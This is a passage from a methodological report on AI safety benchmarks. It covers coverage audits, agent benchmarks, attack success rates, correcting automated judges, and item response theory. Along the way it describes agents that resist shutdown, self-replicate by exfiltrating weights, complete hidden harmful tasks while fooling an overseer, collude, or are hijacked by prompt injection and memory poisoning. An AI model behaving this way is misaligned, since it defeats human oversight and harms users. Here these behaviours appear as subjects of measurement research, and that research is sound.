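| Risk | Questions credited | Largest contributor | Questions on the capability itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 (88.2%) | Hallucination: 104,640 | Manipulating, persuading or deceiving: 642 |
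| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 3,396 (1.7%) | Harmful use of capabilities: 1,857 | Knowledge of such threats: 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 (0.8%) | Lawlessness: 1,353 | Offensive hacking: 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 (0.4%) | Misalignment with human intent: 813 | Evading oversight, self-replication and AI research: 0 |

The 88.2% for manipulation overstates coverage, because most of it comes from ordinary factual questions in MMLU. These count as tests of hallucination because a wrong answer is a false statement. Prandi and colleagues concede that this confuses not knowing something with making it up. Questions about manipulation itself make up 0.3% of the total. Even the 0.4% for loss of control overstates coverage. Most of the 813 misalignment questions come from philosophy exams and test knowledge of ethical theories, and a model with that knowledge could still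 try to escape supervision.

To check Gemini's labels, experts labelled 597 questions by hand, including at least 30 from each benchmark. Three models tried to reproduce the experts' labels, and Gemini came closest. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. These good values mainly reflect agreement on common labels. If only 31 questions in the collection concern hacking, a sample of 597 would contain about 0.1 hacking questions on average. The check therefore shows very little about whether Gemini can recognise a hacking question.

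Some of the labels look doubtful. Gemini marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and none in the other five benchmarks. It gave the hallucination label to exactly the same number of the exam's questions. Difficult exam questions seem unlikely to test for a tendency to do harm, and the experts checked only 30 of them. These labels supply more than half of the coverage credited to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

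The zeros are easier to believe but also less surprising, because nobody would expect a bias test or a commonsense quiz to examine self-replication. The researchers left out coding tests, which seem more relevant to automated AI research than anything they kept. They also left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to their own list of benchmarks.

### Benchmarks for agents

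Some of the missing subjects appear in benchmarks for agents, which are language models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, searched four literature databases between January and March 2026, followed references from three well-known papers, and looked through conference proceedings. They found 40 benchmarks that let an agent act, explicitly measured safety or alignment, and came with enough data, code or detail for others to reproduce them.

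The first author coded all of them from the full papers. Three language models then reviewed the coding and suggested no change to 99.1% of it. Li and colleagues don't count this as independent confirmation, because the existing labels may have influenced the models' output.

The audit sorted the benchmarks into ten risk classes. A benchmark has primary coverage of a risk if testing for that risk is one of its stated aims, and secondary coverage if it has no such aim but some of its test cases involve the risk.

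| Risk class | Example | Benchmarks with primary coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | An agent carries out a fraud at a user's request | 4 |
| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in an email take over the agent | 5 |
| Tool misuse | An agent sends money to the wrong account by mistake | 5 |
| Misaligned goals | An agent breaks the law to meet a sales target | 4 |
| Several agents | Agents secretly collude on prices | 9 |
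| Memory | False information in an agent's stored notes changes what it does later | 7 |
| Environment | A household robot creates a physical hazard | 3 |
| Autonomy and control | An agent resists being shut down | 6 |
| Privacy | An agent passes on confidential data | 6 |
| Robustness | An agent acts safely under one wording of a task and unsafely under another | 0 |

The numbers add up to 49 because some benchmarks have more than one aim.

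Two of the capabilities for which the EU audit found no questions have public tests. RepliBench, from 2025, has 86 tasks on self-replication, including copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of a system and obtaining computers to run them. In SHADE-Arena, also from 2025, an agent has to complete a hidden harmful task while appearing harmless to an overseer. Other benchmarks test for collusion between agents. Prandi and colleagues were therefore wrong to conclude from the lack of questions that no standardised method exists for detecting such capabilities, although they were right that the six general benchmarks don't provide one. The survey of agent benchmarks can't show whether public tests exist for automated AI research, because it excludes tests that measure capability but not safety.

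A class can have large gaps even when the table shows a high count for it. Of the seven benchmarks that cover memory, six are devoted to it, and they mostly test deliberate attacks, such as planting false information in a database that the agent consults. None tests what happens when an agent summarises its own history to save space and loses an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues point to real incidents in which agents lost instructions this way and took destructive actions, with no attacker involved. All three benchmarks in the environment class concern household robots or similar physical agents, so they leave out risks such as malicious software tools that spread from one agent to another.

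Seven benchmarks cover robustness secondarily, but none was designed mainly to check whether an agent behaves consistently or whether one early mistake leads to more over a long task.

### How realistic the agent tests are

In 34 of the 40 agent benchmarks, the agent works in a sandbox, where its actions can't affect the outside world and the tools may be simulated. Four others run real tools in isolated software containers, one uses a language model to simulate the tools, and only one operates on live systems. Twenty-six of the 40 also restrict the agent to a fixed set of tools. An agent can look safe in such a test only because it lacks the means to do damage.

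Li and colleagues go further and argue that realistic tests consistently find more unsafe behaviour. They compare OpenAgentSafety, where agents with real tools behaved unsafely in 50–86% of risky tasks, with ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools and the failure rate was 23.9%. This comparison can't support the claim because the two benchmarks use different tasks, and 23.9% is the rate for ToolEmu's safest agent, while 50–86% is a range. A better test would run the same agents on the same tasks with both real and imitation tools.

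Of the 40 benchmarks in the audit, 24 score safety alone, so an agent that did nothing could get a perfect result. Twelve report usefulness as a separate score, three combine it with safety in one number, and one tests for over-refusal. An agent can also appear safe because it is incompetent. In WASP, a test of web-browsing agents, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents were often unable to finish what the attacker wanted. The benchmark's designers call this "security by incompetence", and this protection would disappear as agents improved.

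Only six benchmarks focus on what an agent might do of its own accord, such as scheming or resisting shutdown, and all six date from 2025 or 2026. In 26 others, the pressure to act unsafely comes from a user, malicious material in the environment or other agents. In the remaining eight, it comes from the task itself, for example when the task rewards an agent for meeting a target it can reach more easily by breaking a rule.

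These benchmarks account for severity as rarely as those in the larger review. Only ToolEmu and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet targets, weight failures by how much harm they would do. In the others, an unnecessary notification can count as much as a transfer of $10,000 to the wrong account. Scoring methods also differ between benchmarks, and Li and colleagues found no consistent ranking of models across the four they compared.

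### Why question counts don't measure depth

A designer can produce thousands of questions with very little new content. Röttger and colleagues describe HolisticBias, which combines 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptive terms to make roughly 460,000 test cases, most of which differ from one another by a word or two. That is more than 5,000 times the number of tasks in RepliBench, but a RepliBench task can require an agent to carry out part of a real process. An audit that counted questions would find that researchers had almost entirely neglected self-replication in favour of bias. That might be true of their priorities, but the count would not measure how well either subject is tested.

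Counting benchmarks instead of questions avoids this problem, but benchmarks can overlap. Of the 59 datasets that Röttger and colleagues found from 2024, 34 were built partly or entirely from older datasets, so ten new benchmarks on the same risk may contain many of the same requests. Language models generated all the prompts or questions in 21 of the 102 datasets released since the start of 2023, and the model was usually a version of GPT-3.5. Benchmarks generated by the same model could repeat the same patterns and have the same gaps even if they had no sentences in common.

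Bias is the clearest case of a risk with many test questions drawn from few sources. BBQ supplies about 96% of the bias questions in the EU audit. BBQ covers nine protected characteristics, but Prandi and colleagues criticize its mainly Western idea of bias and its weak coverage of combinations such as race and gender.

A benchmark can also address the right risk but measure it badly. In the broadest of these reviews, Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined their subject, chose tasks and scored answers. Most of the audits above largely accept a benchmark's stated purpose, so they would count a badly designed test of deception as coverage of deception. Bean and colleagues' review does not fill this gap for safety benchmarks specifically, because it also includes tests of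 ordinary capabilities such as reasoning.

### Languages, images and sound

English dominates the available datasets. Röttger and colleagues found that, as of the end of 2024, 113 of the 144 were in English only and 10 in Chinese only. Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean and Swedish had one each, and the remaining 16 combined English with other languages.

One dataset covers 106 languages, using test cases translated automatically from English. The other 143 datasets together cover 31 languages. Translated test cases can show whether a model still refuses a familiar request in, for example, Swahili, but they won't add the local slurs, scams or political disputes that a native speaker would think of.

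Some of the imbalance may come from how researchers searched for benchmarks. Röttger and colleagues asked for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit, where English speakers are easiest to reach, and Yu and colleagues accepted only papers written in English. Both approaches could miss a benchmark described only in, say, Chinese or Portuguese. Li and colleagues report that benchmarks for agents define harm in overwhelmingly Western and English-centred terms, and that none systematically examines how judgements of safety vary between cultures or legal systems.

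The evidence on images and sound is thinner and older. Rauh and colleagues found few evaluations outside text in 2024, but Röttger and colleagues excluded image and audio datasets, so their collection can't confirm this. In the EU audit, Gemini labelled 9,502 questions as testing whether a model can process several modalities, such as text and images together. These made up 81% of the capability labels it assigned. Most of these questions, however, only describe something visual in words, like a geometry problem that explains its diagram. They don't test whether a model can be tricked by instructions hidden in a photograph, or whether it will make a convincing fake video.

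Agent benchmarks fill a little of this gap, since a few of them test models that control robots partly using camera images. But the later audits focus on other questions and reveal little about how much coverage of images, audio and video has improved since 2024.

### Tests that developers keep private

Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers also commission specialised and often confidential evaluations from outside groups such as METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. Developers also run their own tests, such as the weapons and cybersecurity evaluations that Bowen and colleagues examined.

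These tests add subjects that the six general benchmarks barely cover, including weapons, hacking, autonomous action and deception. It is much harder to establish how thoroughly they cover those subjects, because without the items an outsider can't judge the scoring or give the same test to a rival's model. Developers can have good reasons for secrecy, since detailed questions about weapons may be dangerous to publish and public questions can end up in training data. But an audit can't include tests whose items are secret.

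Prandi and colleagues convincingly take this as support for their main argument, because evidence that only a developer sees can't provide public accountability. But a developer may know a good deal that it hasn't published, or may have run a weak test and been too reassured by the result. It therefore doesn't follow from an audit of six public benchmarks that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous capabilities, as Prandi and colleagues also suggest.

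The existence of public benchmarks doesn't guarantee much information about a given model either. Röttger and colleagues found that developers used only a small fraction of the available safety datasets in the documents accompanying new models, and that practice varied widely from one release to another. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice about self-harm therefore needs to find out which of the suitable benchmarks, if any, the developer ran on that model.

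## When two rates of unsafe answers can be compared

Suppose testers run the same list of harmful requests on two chatbots, and judges mark 40% of the first one's answers as unsafe and 65% of the second's. A buyer wants to know whether the second chatbot is easier to misuse in general, which also depends on requests and answers outside the test. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat an attack success rate as an estimate and ask what it estimates.

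To compare two rates, Chouldechova and colleagues require valid measurement and comparable estimands (the quantities the rates are meant to estimate). To define an estimand, a tester has to settle what counts as a success, which population of harmful goals the test items represent, and the conditions of the attempt, such as how many tries an attacker gets. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often fail the requirement of comparable estimands without saying so, partly because the name "attack success rate" is misleading. The rate counts goals, not attacks, and researchers allow different numbers of attempts per goal.

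### One try against many

In a 2023 study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, Huang and colleagues compared two methods of getting unsafe answers from Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. They reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for the older one. But they generated only one answer to each request with the older method, while with their own they generated 392 (eight under each of 49 settings) and used a scoring program to pick the most promising.

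If each answer has a probability p of being unsafe, independently of the others, the probability of at least one unsafe answer in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is about 0.98.

| Chance of an unsafe answer on one try | In 10 tries | In 50 tries | In 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | almost 100% |

The gap between 89% and 31% therefore can't show which method works better. Both ways of counting are legitimate, since a one-try rate covers the case where someone asks once and a many-try rate covers the case where they keep asking. But a tester comparing two methods or two models has to count the same way for both.

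Chouldechova and colleagues re-ran part of the experiment to see how much the counting rule mattered. They generated 49 answers to each of the same 100 requests under each of the same 49 settings, which differ mainly in how random the model's output is. For the 13B chat model, the one-try rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest levels of randomness, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the output became more random.

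This can happen because an average of 20% can come from very different patterns. If 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the rate is 20% for both one try and 49 tries. If every request succeeds 20% of the time, the one-try rate is also 20%, but nearly every request will succeed at least once in 49 tries. In the experiment, more randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on a given try, but it also gave more requests a small chance of succeeding. A reader who knows only the average one-try rate can't convert it into a many-try rate.

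Extra tries can also make an elaborate method look better than it is. Chu and colleagues tested 17 methods with about 50 tries each and reported a success rate of 88% for the best one on Llama 2 7B Chat. Their baseline, which used the plain requests with only one try each, scored 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the same plain requests 50 times with very random output, at least one try succeeded for 83% of them. They used a different judge, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but much of the method's apparent advantage over the baseline may have come from the extra tries.

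The rate also depends on whether it measures the best single wording across all goals or counts a goal if any wording works. If each of ten standard wordings gets an unsafe answer for a different tenth of the goals, the best single wording succeeds for 10% of goals, but an attacker who can try all ten succeeds for 100%. Researchers have used the label "Top-1" for both kinds of rate.

### Comparing topics

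A model may give unsafe answers to 40% of requests about fraud and 10% of requests about weapons only because the fraud requests were easier to fail on, rather than because it is more vulnerable on fraud. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another, and they note that dataset designers seldom try to make the difficulty equal.

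The comparison would make sense if the requests on each topic were a sample of what real users ask. The difference between the two rates would then show which kind of harmful request the model answers more often in practice, though not that it is inherently weaker on that topic.

### "Harmful" requests that are harmless

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories that AI companies' usage policies restrict. Judges counted between 31% and 52% of the plain requests as successes, depending on the model, and as many as 80–94% in categories such as adult content. These high rates may reflect faulty requests rather than unsafe models. One of the adult content requests asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Any reasonable reading of the policies would allow a model to answer both.

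Chouldechova and colleagues also checked the ten requests on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that complying with one request would clearly violate the policy, complying with two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests ask whether the model *can* produce campaign material, without naming a candidate or an issue. In the published examples, Llama 3 refused the one request where complying would clearly violate the policy. If a judge counts every answer as a success, a model that refused only that request would have a success rate of 90% without having clearly broken the policy.

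Harmless items in a benchmark can skew a comparison even when both models are tested on the same items. Suppose 20 of 100 items are harmless, and both models refuse all 80 harmful ones. If one model answers the 20 harmless requests and the other refuses them, their measured rates of unsafe answers are 20% and 0%. The second model looks safer only because it refuses harmless requests.

### What the judge's mistakes do to a rate

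Even with good items and equal numbers of tries, somebody or something has to decide which answers are unsafe. Let α be the true share of unsafe answers. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of unsafe answers that it correctly flags, and its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The expected reported rate is then

E(rate) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

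Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both produce unsafe answers half the time. The judge is right about 80% of each system's answers, yet it is expected to flag 60% of the first system's answers as unsafe and 46% of the second's. A TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 would give the first rate (0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60), and a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 would give the second. The judge flags too many of the first system's answers and too few of the second's, so equally unsafe systems appear 14 percentage points apart.

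Real judges behave differently with different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe response of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. In another case, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% and 36%. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.3 among three automated judges. It recommends reporting the judge, the model and the output settings with every success label.

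Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates low rates of unsafe answers and understates high ones. For example, a judge that flags 90% of unsafe answers (its TPR) and 30% of safe ones (its FPR) will overstate true rates below 75% and understate those above. If only 2% of a model's answers are unsafe, this judge will report about 31%, and nearly all the answers it flags will be safe. This overstatement matters for safety tests because well-trained models should have low true rates.

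False alarms distort a rate more when each request is tried many times. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, and a model gives 392 safe answers to a request, there is a 98% chance that the judge will flag at least one (assuming its mistakes are independent). The request then counts as a success even though every answer was safe.

### An audit with human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares safety judges with people on 6,642 labelled answers, the largest such check in this report. Four open models gave the answers in response to 100 HarmBench requests, under five kinds of testing that ranged from direct questions to automated searches. People rated each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the instructions wouldn't work.

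On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the accuracy of four widely used judges was often close to 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy also varied with the model being judged. On answers to direct questions, HarmBench's own judge was right about 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B.

These figures understate a judge's accuracy over a whole test. To save effort, the researchers had people label only answers that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which are easy to judge. It also means the audit can't measure how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

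The audit is more informative about the answers that the judge flagged. People considered only 1,437 of these 6,642 answers harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The paper proposes multiplying each reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. In the example it highlights, a method that relies on a large number of tries had the highest reported rate but the lowest adjusted rate.

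Precision measured on one model's answers is hard to use to correct another model's rate, because it depends on the true rate of unsafe answers as well as on the judge. The judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 has a precision of 75% when half the answers are unsafe, and about 6% when 2% are.

Adding judges doesn't reliably help either. For several requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously with each other but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

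### Correcting the rate

If the judge's two error rates are known, anyone can work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. The expected rate can be rewritten as FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α. Subtracting FPR and dividing by the difference gives

α = (rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. In the two-system example, it gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for the first system and (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for the second, so the false difference disappears.

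The correction for the judge's errors becomes unstable when its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are close. An error of two percentage points in the reported rate becomes an error of about three points if TPR − FPR is 0.6, and of 20 points if it is 0.1. If the two are equal, the judge flags safe and unsafe answers equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate. The correction can also give a negative share of unsafe answers, as when the reported rate is 25% and the estimated FPR is 30%, and testers then have to set the share to zero.

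Estimating the judge's error rates on one model and using them for every model saves money on human labels, but it can make a comparison less accurate. In the two-system example, applying the first system's error rates to the second gives (0.46 − 0.30)/0.60, or 27%. The corrected scores are then 50% and 27%, which is further from the truth than the raw 60% and 46%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with real data, although with exam answers rather than harmful ones. He compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, made it look 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting the verdicts with shared error rates widened this false gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3, so a reader would have been confident that Qwen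 was more accurate.

This happened because the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its true positive rate minus its false positive rate was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model removed the falsely certain result, but the new interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful.

Fiedler got better results from another method, PPI++. It starts with the average of the human labels for a model, then adjusts that average by the difference between the judge's average on the large unlabelled set and its average on the labelled answers. A weight controls the size of the adjustment, and shrinks towards zero if the judge is poor, leaving only the human average. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the gap, 14.9 points, was three times too large.

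### How many human labels it takes

The correction needs answers that both people and the judge have marked, including enough unsafe ones to estimate TPR and enough safe ones to estimate FPR. Lee and colleagues derive the variance of the corrected rate:

[rate(1 − rate)/n + (1 − α)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge marks, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe answers that people have labelled. Testers can make the first term very small by running the judge on more answers, but only more human labels will reduce the other two. When unsafe answers are rare, the term with FPR dominates, so most of the extra labelling should go to safe answers. Lee and colleagues propose labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then dividing the remaining labels between the two kinds according to the errors the judge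 made on those answers.

They estimate that about 200 labels can narrow the 95% interval to less than ten percentage points. This case is favourable because the reported rate equals the judge's false positive rate of 0.30, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval loses its lower half, which would be below zero. With 100 answers of each kind, their formula gives about 13 points, so the figure may refer to 200 of each. With the same judge and a true rate of 50%, the variance formula implies that a ten-point interval requires about 640 labels.

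Sometimes it is better to ignore the judge's labels. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) considers a tester who wants to certify that a model's failure rate is below some limit, with at most a 5% risk of passing a model at or above it. The method converts the limit into the failure rate expected from the judge for a model at that limit, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty about the judge. The table applies the paper's formula to a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, and shows the true failure rate at which a model would have about an even chance of passing. The closer this rate is to 25%, the fewer acceptable models the tester rejects.

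| Evidence | True failure rate with an even chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 18% |
| With a judge whose TPR is 0.90 and FPR is 0.30 | 13% |
| With a judge whose TPR is 0.95 and FPR is 0.05 | 21% |
| With the first judge, if its error rates were known exactly | 24% |

Using the mediocre judge makes the test worse than using the human labels alone, even though the judge adds 10,000 verdicts. Most of the loss comes from having to estimate the judge's error rates from 100 answers. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "Oracle Gap", and it occurs with all the practical methods they tried.

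*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of human labels more efficiently. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a range that the labelled answers make plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces random variation. The mean squared error fell by up to about 9%, or about 30% when answers were also grouped by the judge's confidence, and the gains were largest where labels were scarcest. These gains are useful, but the method still needs human labels.

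All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If experts disagree about what counts as hate speech, the judge's corrected rate reflects the views of the people who did the labelling.

### Whether standard test suites solve the problem

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, another public collection, exist largely to make results comparable. They standardize much of the experimental setup, so anyone who follows the same protocol for two models will avoid comparing a result from 392 tries with a result from one.

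That prevents many failures of the first condition, but Chouldechova and colleagues reply that it doesn't guarantee the second. The same judge can make different mistakes on different models, as HarmBench's judge did in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. HarmBench's designers fixed the length of answers because longer ones produced lower success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's errors caused the lower rates, since adding words to the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless. Fixing the length keeps that error constant but doesn't show how large it is.

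Scores can stop being comparable over time even when the procedure stays the same. If a developer trains a new model on the benchmark's items, the new model's score no longer measures the same thing as the old model's. Comparisons also don't always require identical procedures. To compare how often a chatbot in Canada gives toxic answers in English and in French, testers need one definition of toxicity but different requests and perhaps different judges.

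*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests keeping only the requests on which judges do well. Its selection of 41 requests raised judges' average accuracy from 57% to 70%, so 30% of verdicts were still wrong. Dropping the other requests also reduces coverage if they involve subtler harms.

Scores from a standard suite would be easier to compare if the suite published a sample of human labels for every model it ranks. Fiedler recommends that evaluators report the judge's true positive rate (TPR), false positive rate (FPR) and the difference between them for each model, with confidence intervals, and state whether they have corrected the scores. A shared correction can mislead even when these diagnostics look good. On mathematics questions, his two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's error rates looked similar enough to use one correction for both, but that correction put Gemma 8.9 points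 behind. When results are this close or the judge is poor, he advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the method with the most favourable estimate.

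## Putting models on one scale with item response theory

Correcting a judge's errors doesn't make scores comparable if the models took different tests. Two models could each pass 73 of 100 items even though one model's items were much harder. Exam boards face the same problem when students sit different papers in different years, and many solve it with item response theory, which estimates item difficulty and students' ability together on one scale.

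### Ability and difficulty

The simplest version, the one-parameter model, gives the probability of a pass as

P(pass) = σ(θ − b)

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and σ is again the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). On a test of refusals, "ability" means a model's unobserved tendency to respond safely, and a difficult item is one that even fairly safe models tend to fail. A model passes an item 50% of the time when its ability equals the item's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

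Suppose every item on A's list has a difficulty of −1 and every item on B's list has a difficulty of 1. A's ability is then 0, because σ(0 − (−1)) = 0.73, and B's is 2, because σ(2 − 1) = 0.73. Although their raw scores are equal, A would pass about 27% of B's list, and B would pass about 95% of A's.

### What links two tests

That calculation assumes the difficulties are already known. If A took only the first list and B only the second, their results aren't enough to determine the difficulties. B's list could be two units harder and B two units better, or the lists could be equally hard and the models equally good. In both cases, the expected score is 73% for each model.

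Testing a third model on both lists would settle the question, because its ability is the same on both. If it passed 88% of A's list and 50% of B's, its ability would be two units above the difficulty of A's list and equal to the difficulty of B's, so B's list would be two units harder. Comparing A and B on items that the two lists share would also work. If A passed 50% of those items and B passed 88%, B's ability would be two units higher.

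*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) compared students who sat exams written by AI with students who sat exams made from standardized test questions, using shared pre-test questions to place both groups on one scale. In AI testing, such links often arise by accident. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Data* describes LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that has grown over time. Newer models took all 1,055 problems, but some older ones took only the first 713 or 880, so the early problems link the two groups.

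*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulated gaps of this kind and found that plain averages ranked the models wrongly, while item response theory recovered the true order. The simulation generated its data from the same kind of formula that it then fitted, so it shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold but doesn't test whether they hold for real models.

An error in one model's results can distort the scores of many others. If the only model that took both lists had been trained on the answers to A's list, its score on that list would be too high, and B's list would look harder than it is. The ability estimates for all the models that took only B's list would then be too high.

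### An arbitrary zero and unit

Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each θ − b unchanged, so the results can't determine where zero is, and researchers choose it by convention. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) sets the average ability of its models to zero. An ability of 0 then means average for that group of models, not halfway between safe and unsafe. The same model would get a different number in a stronger group.

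In the one-parameter formula above, one unit multiplies the odds of a pass by about 2.7. That factor is also a convention, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the steepness of the curve gives the same predictions. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more strongly that even equal steps on such a scale come from modelling assumptions. A move from 0 to 1 changes the odds by the same factor as a move from 4 to 5, but the method doesn't show that the two are equal increases in safety.

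### Items that separate models more sharply

The two-parameter model, the capability curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues adapted for propensities, adds a slope for each item:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

The slope a, the item's discrimination, measures how sharply the item separates models above its difficulty from those below. With a = 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time. With a = 0.5, a model needs to be two units above the difficulty to pass at the same rate.

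Under the one-parameter model, two models with the same number of passes on the same items always get the same ability. Under the two-parameter model they may not, as *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out. The best-fitting ability is the one at which

Σ a·x = Σ a·P(pass)

where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the sums run over all items. Each pass therefore counts in proportion to its item's slope. Take ten items of difficulty 0, five with a slope of 2 and five with a slope of 0.5. A model that passes four of the steep items and one of the shallow ones gets an ability of 0.45. A model that passes one steep item and four shallow ones gets −0.45, though both passed five out of ten.

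This weighting needs some thought in a safety test, because the slope does not reflect how much harm a failure would cause. A request for song lyrics that separates the models well could count for more than a request about nerve agents that they handle erratically. Items can also have negative slopes, meaning that models that are weaker overall tend to do better on them. Balkır and colleagues drop such items as uninformative. That is sensible when the aim is to rank models with little testing, but in a safety test, a request that the best-scoring models fail most often might be the most worth examining.

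### Items that behave differently for one developer

The scale assumes that an item is equally difficult for every model. Suppose one developer has trained its models heavily on phishing requests. A phishing item might then have a difficulty of 0 for its models and 1 for everyone else's. At an ability of 0, its models would pass 50% of the time and the others 27%. Psychometricians call this difference in difficulty differential item functioning. It compares only models of equal ability, so it doesn't show which developer's models are safer overall.

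Stewart and colleagues looked for it in the HarmBench results of 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands of ability and compared the two developers' pass rates within each band, item by item. To set a threshold, they simulated 5,000 tables of results with no developer differences. Thirteen of the 398 items exceeded that threshold. Even if all 13 favoured the same developer as strongly as possible, they could shift a raw score by only about three percentage points.

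When the researchers estimated separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text, only one item was still flagged. A model's overall ability may be a poor match for its ability on one type of request, which would explain the other flags. But the researchers estimated the narrower abilities from the same items they were checking, so the estimates may have absorbed real differences between developers. A comparison of closed models with open ones flagged no items, although the closed models averaged 0.78 and the open models 0.51.

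The same analysis casts doubt on using one scale for all of HarmBench. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses and predicted them from the rest. With a single ability per model, the two-parameter formula gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of 63% (the geometric mean implied by their error figures). With a separate ability for each of the three types of request, it gave 77%. Copyright requests seem to account for most of the gap, perhaps because reproducing a text depends on having memorized it. Without them, the figures were 75% with one ability and 76% with two. The second ability improved predictions in all five repetitions, but the improvement was small, so using a single scale for the remaining items loses little predictive accuracy.

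### Whole benchmarks on one scale

Most developers publish a total for each benchmark and not the result for each item. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore treat each whole benchmark as if it were one large item:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly the score rises as capability increases. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the research organisation Epoch AI, fitted this curve to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover about a fifth of the possible combinations, so the researchers kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks to make sure the benchmarks had models in common. They set the scale's zero and unit by fixing D at 0 and α at 1 for WinoGrande, a commonsense test. On this scale, GPT-4 has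 an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with more convenient numbers. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, on its medium setting, at 150. *Interpreting ECI* gives some idea of what a few points mean. A version of GPT-5 nano with an index of 138.8 solved 8% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and a version of GPT-5 mini with an index of 142.0 solved 19%.

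The benchmarks in the 2025 paper cover mathematics, science, programming, general knowledge, commonsense, video and computer use. Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, is the only one that directly tests a dangerous capability, and none tests refusal or any other safeguard. The index therefore measures general capability, and a high value is neither a good nor a bad safety result. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models.

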